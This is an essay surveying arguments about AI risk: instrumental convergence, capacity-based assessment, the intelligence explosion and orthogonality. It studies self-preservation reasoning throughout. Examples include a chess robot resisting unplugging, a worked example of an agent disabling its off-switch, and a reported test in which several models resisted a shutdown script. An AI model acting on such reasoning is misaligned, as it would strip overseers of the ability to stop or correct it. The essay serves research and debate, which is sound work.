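# Studying AI Risk Through Specific Capacities: Prediction, Planning and Self-Modification

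## Instrumental reasoning and its component capacities

Instrumental reasoning means choosing actions because they help bring about a further goal. People file tax returns, for example, because not filing brings trouble that gets in the way of what they care about. A violinist and a property developer may have no ambitions in common and still both file for this reason. Arguments that capable AI systems could become dangerous rest largely on a similar claim, that systems with very different goals would have reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep people from interfering, even if no builder gave them those aims.

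Researchers can study that danger in two broad ways. They can treat general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as a single property and ask how much of it a system has. Or they can break instrumental reasoning into specific capacities that they can compare between systems, such as predicting what an action will lead to or comparing plans several steps long. This second approach is called decomposition, which means explaining or assessing a risk through the separate capacities it requires. Which approach is more informative depends partly on what the original arguments meant by "intelligence".

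### Drives and convergent goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave the argument its first well-known form. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems would come to model their own workings and improve themselves. As they improved, they would make their goals explicit as utility functions (rules that assign a number to each outcome) and act increasingly like the rational agents of economic theory. They would then protect their utility functions from change and themselves from harm, and would acquire resources and use them efficiently.

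His favourite illustration is a robot whose goal is to play chess. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro reasons that the robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it gives a very low score to actions that would let this happen and acts to prevent them. The argument doesn't depend on fear of death or on anything specific to chess. Omohundro (2013) extended it in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since its utility function puts no negative weight on murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because it could use the money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

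Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why a chess robot would resist being unplugged and could explain it to friends. The logic is simple, but it assumes the robot can foresee how being switched off would affect its chess, since otherwise it would have no reason to protect its plug. In the talk, Omohundro attaches this condition to a related point, that a system will see the need to make its goals clear as long as it has some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

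The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger, and we would not normally say that people have a drive to do their taxes (the tax return example above is his). His companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to arrive at decent aims by itself.

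Bostrom names five convergent goals and says when the reason for pursuing each one weakens. These goals correspond fairly well to the four groups into which Omohundro sorted his drives in 2013.

| Bostrom's convergent goal | Nearest drive in Omohundro's grouping | When the reason weakens, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | The agent is software with exact duplicates, so losing one copy matters little |
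| Keeping its final goals | Self-protection, with the utility function as the most precious part | Changing a goal lets the agent make promises that others can check |
| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement | Reliable expert advice is at hand, or learning costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | Efficiency | Development costs outweigh the expected use |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | The agent lacks cheap means of gathering more, or rivals already hold what there is |

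Bostrom thinks a program that can be copied may care little about any particular copy, but Omohundro expects it to still protect itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

A larger dispute concerns the thesis's step from "this would help" to "agents will do it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims with an example. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To get from usefulness to catastrophe, one has to show that artificial agents will want power so much, and care so little about the harm to everyone else, that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to get it. Omohundro's chess robot does rob banks, but its utility function contains only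 chess. Omohundro would not deny that other values matter, since he says the drives are likely to do harm if designers do not counter them with prosocial terms. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about how closely real systems will resemble that single-minded robot.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He doubts that the claim predicts much, because one cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes from criticisms of this sort that the safety concern still stands, but that its defenders need to provide more evidence than the early presentations suggested, which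 seems right.

### What Bostrom meant by intelligence

The convergence thesis is about intelligent agents, and Bostrom used "intelligence" more narrowly than most people do, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition includes prediction and planning by name. Self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, weights, memory, tools or goals, is one way to achieve cognitive enhancement, which is on the list of convergent goals.

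*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition covers results and leaves open how the agent gets them. In principle, one agent could reach its score by planning far ahead, while another reached the same score with a huge stock of good habits. Everitt and colleagues think the definition captures what matters for control, since if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the much higher score will typically get its way. That is a serious reason to care about overall ability, because how an agent prevails may matter little if the worry is about which one does.

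Bostrom writes that an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence rises, other things being equal. Because he defines intelligence as a set of skills, it is natural to ask which of them produces this effect. A weather model predicts well but does not compare plans, so better forecasts alone will not make it protect itself. Everitt and colleagues report a related view from the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that an increasingly automated process of AI research could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that plans towards a goal, and that avoiding goal-driven agents with long-term plans may avoid some of the danger. They also cite a reply from Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, who argue that people will have strong incentives to give specialised tools more general abilities. This prediction about developers may well be true, but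 it does not show that competence and long-range planning are inseparable.

Is the danger from instrumental reasoning better understood by studying its components or by asking how generally intelligent a system is? *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which deals with AI systems escaping human direction, makes a practical case for studying components. It claims that splitting the risk into factors replaces an intractable assessment with tractable measurements and can show which factor drives the risk in a particular model. Measuring components separately would add little if the capacities rise together so closely that one overall score works just as well, and it would miss the danger if the danger comes only from their combination. A more basic question is whether the argument for risk needs general intelligence at all, which the philosopher David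 Chalmers took up in 2010 for self-improving machines.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Under either approach, it is easy to confuse a system's capacity (what it can do) with its propensity (what it tends to do), and to confuse both with what its surroundings let it do.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model the difference between ability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success is a logistic curve, σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success most likely within an ideal range. Their question about risk offers a choice between $10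 for certain, $30 with probability 0.5 and $500 with probability 0.01, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Across six families of language models, they found that measures of ability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did separately. The propensities they tested were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue and a readiness to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. They did not test power-seeking, so the result supports distinguishing propensity from ability but is little evidence of how dangerous any model is.

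*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The instruction presumably didn't reduce GPT-5's skill, so the drop reflects a change in how the model tended to use it.

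Thorstad also reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by telling them they could shut themselves down by asking for the next problem as before. Some of what looked like stubborn resistance may therefore have been confusion about what the researchers wanted.

Opportunity depends on a system's surroundings. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide it into the deployment context (what people use the system for, and where), the affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world) and the permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with those resources). They concentrate on these partly because researchers poorly understand the relevant abilities and propensities, whereas operators can already withdraw permissions. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*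 (2026), even when a system has worrying abilities and tendencies, the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on how critical the processes it interacts with are and how much access it has.

Abilities, propensities and circumstances can be hard to tell apart in practice. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in frontier models, repeats a list of risk factors that puts situational awareness among the abilities, which seems right, and "multi-agent dynamics" among the propensities. But the way several systems interact seems to be at least as much a feature of their circumstances as a tendency of any one system.

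### An agent with an off-switch

A Scientific American article describes a hypothetical robot whose sole directive, to fetch coffee, is enough to give it a strong incentive to disable its off-switch.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit for each step it runs. Before it earns each unit, there is a 0.1 chance that its operators switch it off permanently. The agent can disable the switch at the start, in which case it loses the first two units but can no longer be switched off. It chooses the plan with the higher expected total over its planning horizon of h steps.

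If the agent leaves the switch alone, it collects the first unit with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on down to 0.9^h for the last, for an expected total of 9(1 − 0.9^h) units. If it disables the switch, it gets h − 2 units for certain (for h ≥ 2). With a horizon of seven steps, leaving the switch alone yields 4.70 units on average and disabling it yields 5, so the agent disables the switch.

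These formulas have no term for a wish to survive or for obedience. The missing obedience term decides the result, because the margin in favor of tampering with the switch is only about 0.30 units. An agent with the same abilities that assigned a penalty of half a unit to defying its operators would leave the switch alone. Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrates the same point without numbers. In his paper on shutdown, he makes a matching objection to the general argument, which is that showing self-preservation serves one goal does not show that it serves an agent's goals taken together. The switch example also assumes that the agent can reach the switch. If the switch were in a locked room, the agent would make the same calculation but could not act on it.

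Even with that tendency and that opportunity fixed, the agent needs some ability to make the choice. It must predict the 0.1 danger at each step and how disabling the switch would change it. It must also compare two plans over their whole length, since disabling earns nothing in the first two steps. The most similar published model, which is by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and is set out by Thorstad, requires less of this comparison. Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably choose prevention. One of those assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows from these actions, not which one it takes, so prevention has no drawback in itself. When disabling the switch means giving up two units, a preference for staying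 on does not determine the choice, and the agent has to calculate whether the expected gain outweighs that loss.

The agent must also know that it has a switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to strategies outside the game. The objection looks sound for that kind of program, since being unplugged is not among the positions it searches. The post then raises the rejoinder that an algorithm could have a wider search space. The agent in the example does have one, because the set-up put "disable the switch" on its list of plans. Without that entry, the agent would run until its operators stopped it, however well it forecast and however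 far ahead it planned.

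## Whether the case for AI risk needs general intelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It would make instrumental reasoning much more worrying, because an agent with a reason to disable its off-switch is far more dangerous if its operators can't outwit it.

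Good's argument appears to need general intelligence, since his machine beats people at everything. Even critics often grant that this property exists. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, but assumes that intelligence exists and that people can measure and compare it.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) begins with the same assumption and then tries to do without it. Some researchers deny that "intelligence" names any single thing, and abilities that occur together in humans might not do so in machines. He therefore restates the argument in terms of specific cognitive capacities, in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

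### An explosion in a single capacity

The restated argument uses two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity whose effects people care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or take over the world. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. For the danger from instrumental reasoning, planning could serve as H.

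To make this exact, Chalmers gives each system a positive number for each capacity. G(x) is system x's score on capacity G, and G′(x) is the highest score on G among the systems that x can create. He then defines two relations.

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever system a scores higher than system b on G, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). A system with 10% more G has at least 10% more H.
- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every value y, there is a value x such that any system with G above x has H above y. Enough G eventually brings any amount of H, though possibly at a very poor rate.

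The argument has two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us. People can create a system with more G than they have, and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems "downstream" from us, meaning those in a chain of creation that starts with people and has more G at each link.
2. G loosely tracks H in those systems.

Chalmers concludes that there will be systems with far more G and H than humans have, unless something stops earlier systems from using their ability to create others.

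Suppose human programmers score 100 and can build a system that scores 110. The new system has 1.1 times our G, so by strict tracking the best system it can build is at least 1.1 times as good as the best we can build, with a score of at least 121. That system can build one that scores at least 133.1, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1^n. This lower bound reaches a hundredfold rise when n ≥ ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3, so 49 generations are enough.

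The second premise is much weaker than the first. In Chalmers's illustration, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, which takes 73 generations if G grows 10% per generation. But loose tracking also allows H to rise by only one unit each time G grows tenfold. If humans start with an H of 1, doubling it then takes 25 generations and a hundredfold rise takes 2,392. Both cases satisfy the premise, but only the first looks much like an explosion.

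The induction also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years if each took a month, and 49 years if each took a year. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate assumption that later systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

Chalmers relaxes the premises in several ways. Strict tracking has to hold only for some type of system that can keep producing its own type, and only for as many generations as the rise requires. G and H can also amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to higher values of each. The process could start with a system that has much less overall intelligence than a person, if that system could improve itself or design better successors. This helps with one of Walsh's objections, which Everitt and colleagues summarise as saying that believers treat the human level as a critical threshold.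 Chalmers's version depends instead on whether a system can create another with more G than it has.

Another relaxation, especially relevant to risk, is that G need only track the ability to create systems that have H, not H itself. In Chalmers's example, a good designer may be no happier than anyone else but could still be good at creating happy systems. Similarly, a program that writes excellent code but never looks more than one step ahead could be harmless itself and still build a long-range planner.

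So the case for an explosion requires particular relations between specific capacities, but not general intelligence. Chalmers says it is an open question how far these capacities correlate. He sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that systems use their capacity to create other systems. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivational, for example that people or machines decide against building successors. The outcome therefore also depends on propensities and opportunities, which even a complete account of the capacities would leave out.

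### Whether the gains would keep coming

Strict tracking between G and G′ is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that designers get better at making intelligent systems in proportion to their own intelligence. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, capacity approaches a limit of 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, or about 1.21 times its starting level, even if the gains continue forever.

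Improvement can also continue without limit but be too slow to be of much use. If the nth generation gains 10%/n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total improvement has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes about 6 × 10^19 generations.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responds to 26 commentaries on his article. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that exponentially shrinking gains reach a limit. Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked how the argument defines the next generation, as a system that improves on the last by at least a fixed amount. This is correct, but the difficulty then lies in the premise that such generations will keep appearing. Chalmers accepts that this premise is open to question, and says he was mildly disappointed that no commentator examined the proportionality thesis, since his argument may largely depend on it.

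In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent notion, and he accepts in a footnote that the argument for the singularity may not need it. He objects to the claim about growth, so his objection applies to G as much as to intelligence.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He says a relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that growth would continue through many generations. He also doubts that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the difference between Turing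 and an average person was small. The doubt about the machines' design ability seriously damages the example, because a self-amplifying G has to produce more G, and a machine that calculates well but designs nothing ends the chain after one step. Current AI systems help write code for their successors, which weakens the doubt about whether machines can design but doesn't show that the gains are proportionate.

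Thorstad's positive case is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and transistor counts kept doubling only because of huge increases in labour and capital. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, since it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it. Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If nine-tenths of a computation can run arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster.

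The semiconductor record can support either side, though. Progress continued because the effort grew as fast as the difficulty, and self-improving systems would add to the effort. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate of improvement as the design effort divided by the resistance to improvement. If one generation is 10% better at research than the last, and the remaining improvements are 5% harder to find, the next generation's gain rises from 10% to about 10.5%. If they are 20% harder to find, the gain falls to about 9.2%. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect increasing difficulty. His examples from drugs and transistors show that the first case can't be assumed, but they don't determine which case would apply to AI.

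Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument that illustrates the same problem. A teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested to him that a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at everything including teaching teachers, would set off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and because human brains have limited room for improvement. AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but anyone who relies on Good's argument has to show that it does.

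### What the numbers measure

Using these percentages assumes that a capacity has a scale on which "10% more" means something. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) largely agrees with Chalmers but complains that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. Hutter, who had already defined intelligence with Shane Legg, thinks we need to answer that question before we can say what an intelligence explosion would be.

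Hutter illustrates the difficulty with chess. Perfect play exists in theory, so let a perfect player have intelligence I = 1. Programs might then improve from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, with gains of 10% and then about 0.9%, which looks like progress slowing down. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), they score 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly better than one at 0.99. He adds that in a society of near-perfect agents, a tiny advantage might still decide which of them survives.

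Some of Thorstad's evidence is open to this objection. He reports a finding by Neil Thompson and colleagues that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in several fields, including chess and Go, where they measured performance in Elo ratings. But on the usual Elo formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

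Chalmers acknowledges in the original article that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise would be too human-centred, Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

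Specific capacities make this reply stronger because some of them have natural units. A planning horizon is a number of steps, and a forecaster's error is the gap between a probability and what happened. Suppose the agent in the switch example starts with a horizon of six steps. It expects 4.22 units if it leaves the switch alone and 4 if it disables it, so it leaves it alone. If the horizon then grows by 10%, 5% and 2.5% over three successors, it reaches 6.6, 6.93 and 7.10 steps. The third successor can count seven full steps, so it disables the switch. The example shows that a capacity can become dangerous without explosive growth, although it is a favourable case because the agent began just short of the point where its choice changes.

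Hutter's other concern is that people confuse speed with intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, nobody inside would notice, and a program is not obviously more intelligent because it produces the same outputs as another in half the time. Chalmers replies that we can distinguish faster hardware from better algorithms reasonably well and then stipulate which kind of improvement counts as intelligence. The distinction matters less for risk, because a system that could do five years of the Manhattan Project's work in a second would be extremely hard to control even if each step of its reasoning were no better than a physicist's.

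### Instrumental intelligence and the choice of goals

An explosion is only half of the usual argument for catastrophe. The other half is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which keeps a system's final goals independent of its intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the two halves use the word "intelligence" in different senses. They state the argument as follows:

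1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably. The first is about general intelligence, something like human intelligence but more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises do use "intelligence" in these two different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

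Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think better of it, and perhaps a superintelligence could too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. DeepMind's AlphaGo was already better than people at finding means to an end, but it couldn't threaten anyone, because it considered nothing outside the board. To be dangerous, it would have to step outside this "frame" and consider power supplies and people. Müller and Cannon regard stepping outside frames as a mark of general intelligence. They compare an agent that can do this to a general who decides which battles are worth fighting, rather than a foot soldier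 who carries out orders.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved "AlphaGo+++". According to the standard argument, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it couldn't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this dividing line arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he cannot think of any part of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent system could, and sometimes would, reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard for judging the alternatives, and the standard it has is its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, and the system considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will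 compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful system offers it 10^17 paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy it otherwise.

He also finds "accessible" ambiguous. It could mean that a system can consider a proposition, or that it can conclude the proposition is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. An agent that values only Go victories can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but it will reject the proposition because the utility is zero in its terms.

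This reply assumes that no moral truth would move the agent anyway. Häggström acknowledges this, and says his reasoning would fail only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act accordingly. He doubts that all three hold but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also admits that his case is somewhat circular, since he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what is in dispute.

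Häggström seems to me to have the stronger case on whether the argument is valid. A system can consider a wider range of facts without changing how it ranks outcomes. In the switch example, adding "disable the switch" to the agent's list of plans widens its frame, but the agent still earns one unit per step and values nothing else. It could predict in detail how upset its operators would be and give this no weight. Such an agent involves no contradiction, so the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary can be drawn between what the agent believes and what it values.

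This reply does not answer their question about frames. Good search within a game doesn't give a system any knowledge of the world outside it, so "instrumental intelligence" in the thin sense that fits AlphaGo is not enough to create the danger. The agent also needs a broad world model (an internal representation it can use to predict the effects of its actions) and some knowledge of its own circumstances. Researchers can name and test for both capacities, and neither requires the agent to be superior at everything.

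When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not discover a worthier goal and adopt it, Häggström answered that a system which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer makes it true by definition that final goals are fixed, so we learn little from it about how trained systems will behave when they reflect on their goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that all of them are about equally likely. Häggström's reasoning supports the first claim, but estimating the risk requires something closer to the second, or at least some evidence about which pairings developers will produce.

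Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be a general superintelligence.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, identifies three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do; a single measurable quantity like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, as in his earlier paper. The post rates how likely four steps of Bostrom's argument are under each meaning.

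| Step in Bostrom's argument | Most or all human cognitive tasks | A single quantity | Prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick takeoff | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change to goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

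The post doesn't rate all four steps as likely in any column. It concedes that the ratings are subjective, and some are too confident. It calls absurd goals highly unlikely in a system with every human ability because such a system could ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires. A commenter replies that some people with a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills have still had terrible aims.

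A better objection, in the quick takeoff row, is that Bostrom's growth equation needs a single variable, which a collection of separate human abilities doesn't supply. The same commenter suggests that a system could improve several variables at once, which is close to what Chalmers's jointly self-amplifying capacities would do. This answers the mathematical objection, but the growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks then have to hold for each variable that matters, since any one could become the bottleneck.

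### Learning as a source of missing capacities

A list of capacities describes a system only at one moment, which is the best reason to also keep a general notion of intelligence. Hutter contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that excelled at chess and could do nothing else, with humans and other higher animals, which perform well in a wide range of environments. If a harm requires five capacities and a system has four, testers may reasonably conclude that it can't yet cause the harm. That conclusion is quite secure for a system like Deep Blue, but for one that can learn any domain, it holds only until the system learns the fifth capacity.

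Suppose the agent in the switch example has no plan for disabling the switch because it doesn't know the switch exists. If it can learn only to predict its rewards better, it may never find out, but if it can learn from any text it reads, it might read about the switch in its own documentation and add a plan to disable it. With the same broad ability, it might also learn how often operators shut systems down, or a better way to compare plans, although nobody trained it to learn either.

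People will also want to build systems that learn broadly. Chalmers considers limiting what AI systems can do, for example by building ones that answer questions but have no goals of their own. He thinks such systems might be safer and a useful first step. But he suspects the best route to intelligence may be a general one, and that in the long run someone will build systems with abilities like ours.

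Being able to learn something is different from having learned it. Thorstad remarks that plenty of people in Turing's day were cleverer than he was but far worse at designing intelligent machines. They presumably could have learned much of what he knew, but they had spent their time on other things. An AI system also needs data, practice and some way of keeping what it learns, and its operators control some of these. A model whose weights stay fixed after training can pick up new information while it works, but may lose it when the session ends unless it has a memory to store it in. Learning more also doesn't by itself give a system a motive.

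General learning ability can therefore go on the list as a separate capacity. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Testers could use such a measure to estimate how long the gaps in a system's other capacities are likely to last. If they find that an agent plans six steps ahead, for example, they should also want to know how much training it needed to improve from five steps to six.

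## How researchers choose which capacities to study

Adding general learning ability to the list raises the question of how to decide what else belongs there. Researchers and regulators have drawn up such lists in at least four ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work back from a harm | One harm and an account of how it would happen | Capacities that the harm seems to require | The harm may have another route that doesn't need them |
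| Work forward from a taxonomy | A list of capacities and a list of risks | Combinations of capacities that might be enough for a risk | There are too many combinations, and it is easy to invent a story for each |
| Survey earlier research | Published work on many kinds of system | Characteristics with a possible link to safety | Nobody may have tested the link |
| Write a list into rules | Expert drafts, comments and legal limits | Sources of risk for developers to consider | The entries are of very different kinds |

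Statisticians can also derive abilities from the way test scores rise and fall together, but that method depends on whether the capacities improve together.

### Working back from a danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, used the first method in *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He wanted to work out which real-world abilities AI systems would gain at each cognitive threshold, and which safety problems would follow.

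One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that resists when someone presses its off-switch. He says that two properties, for example, would be enough to cause this. The first is "big-picture strategic awareness", which means the AI knows that it is a computer, that it has an off-switch, and that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone uses the switch. The second is consequentialism, which here means working back from a goal to the actions that would bring it about, across many domains. He treats the combination as the threshold at which designers might need to start thinking about off-switches.

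A consequentialist agent models P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given action X, and selects an X that makes Y likely. In the switch example, suppose Y is collecting at least five units over seven steps. Disabling the switch makes Y certain, while leaving it alone gives Y a probability of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so an agent that selects for Y disables the switch. Yudkowsky says that, other things being equal, selecting actions this way is enough for an agent to use convergent instrumental strategies, if they are among the actions it can effectively search.

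An agent that had to find the plan unaided would need to connect several fields of knowledge. Yudkowsky compares narrow AI systems to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. He thinks reasoning across domains probably requires generality, and he includes general intelligence among his properties as the most obvious route to the others. Self-improvement is another route. Some people expect it to require general intelligence, but he says nobody knows that it does.

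Separating the properties also suggests an order in which they might appear. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might roughly understand the big picture, and so have a reason to resist its programmers, before it understood things like mobile phones and internet security. There could then be a period when it wanted to avoid shutdown but wasn't yet good at doing so.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works back from a much larger harm, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He focuses on systems with three properties:

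- *Advanced capabilities*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

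A strategically aware planner can predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo counts as a planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because it may not be using the plan to choose its own actions.

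Carlsmith does not assume that the system is "AGI", a superintelligence or a match for humans at everything. It need not maximise expected utility, have simple or long-term objectives, or plan in all circumstances. It may be unable to modify itself or to learn after training. It may consist of many interacting systems that don't plan individually, and even a system that can only answer questions could qualify as a planner. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because doubting that self-improving superintelligence is possible is not by itself a reason to doubt any of the three properties.

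Yudkowsky and Carlsmith largely agree about planning and awareness. Carlsmith adds a third property because he considers a larger harm. The agent in the switch example would resist being shut down even if it had no talent for science or persuasion, but it would hardly threaten humanity. The capacities required therefore depend on the danger, and a list drawn up for one danger may be too long or too short for another.

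Carlsmith doesn't claim that his three properties are enough for catastrophe. He says he chose thresholds closer to "necessary" than "sufficient" for danger, and doubts that any good threshold is both. In his argument, catastrophe also depends on whether developers have strong incentives to build the systems, whether the systems seek power in unintended ways, and whether anyone corrects them in time. In 2021 he estimated about a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems at feasible cost by 2070, and about a 5% chance that the systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then. Those figures imply about a one in thirteen chance of catastrophe if people can build the systems. He later raised his overall estimate of catastrophe to more than 10%.

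### Looking for a route around the requirement

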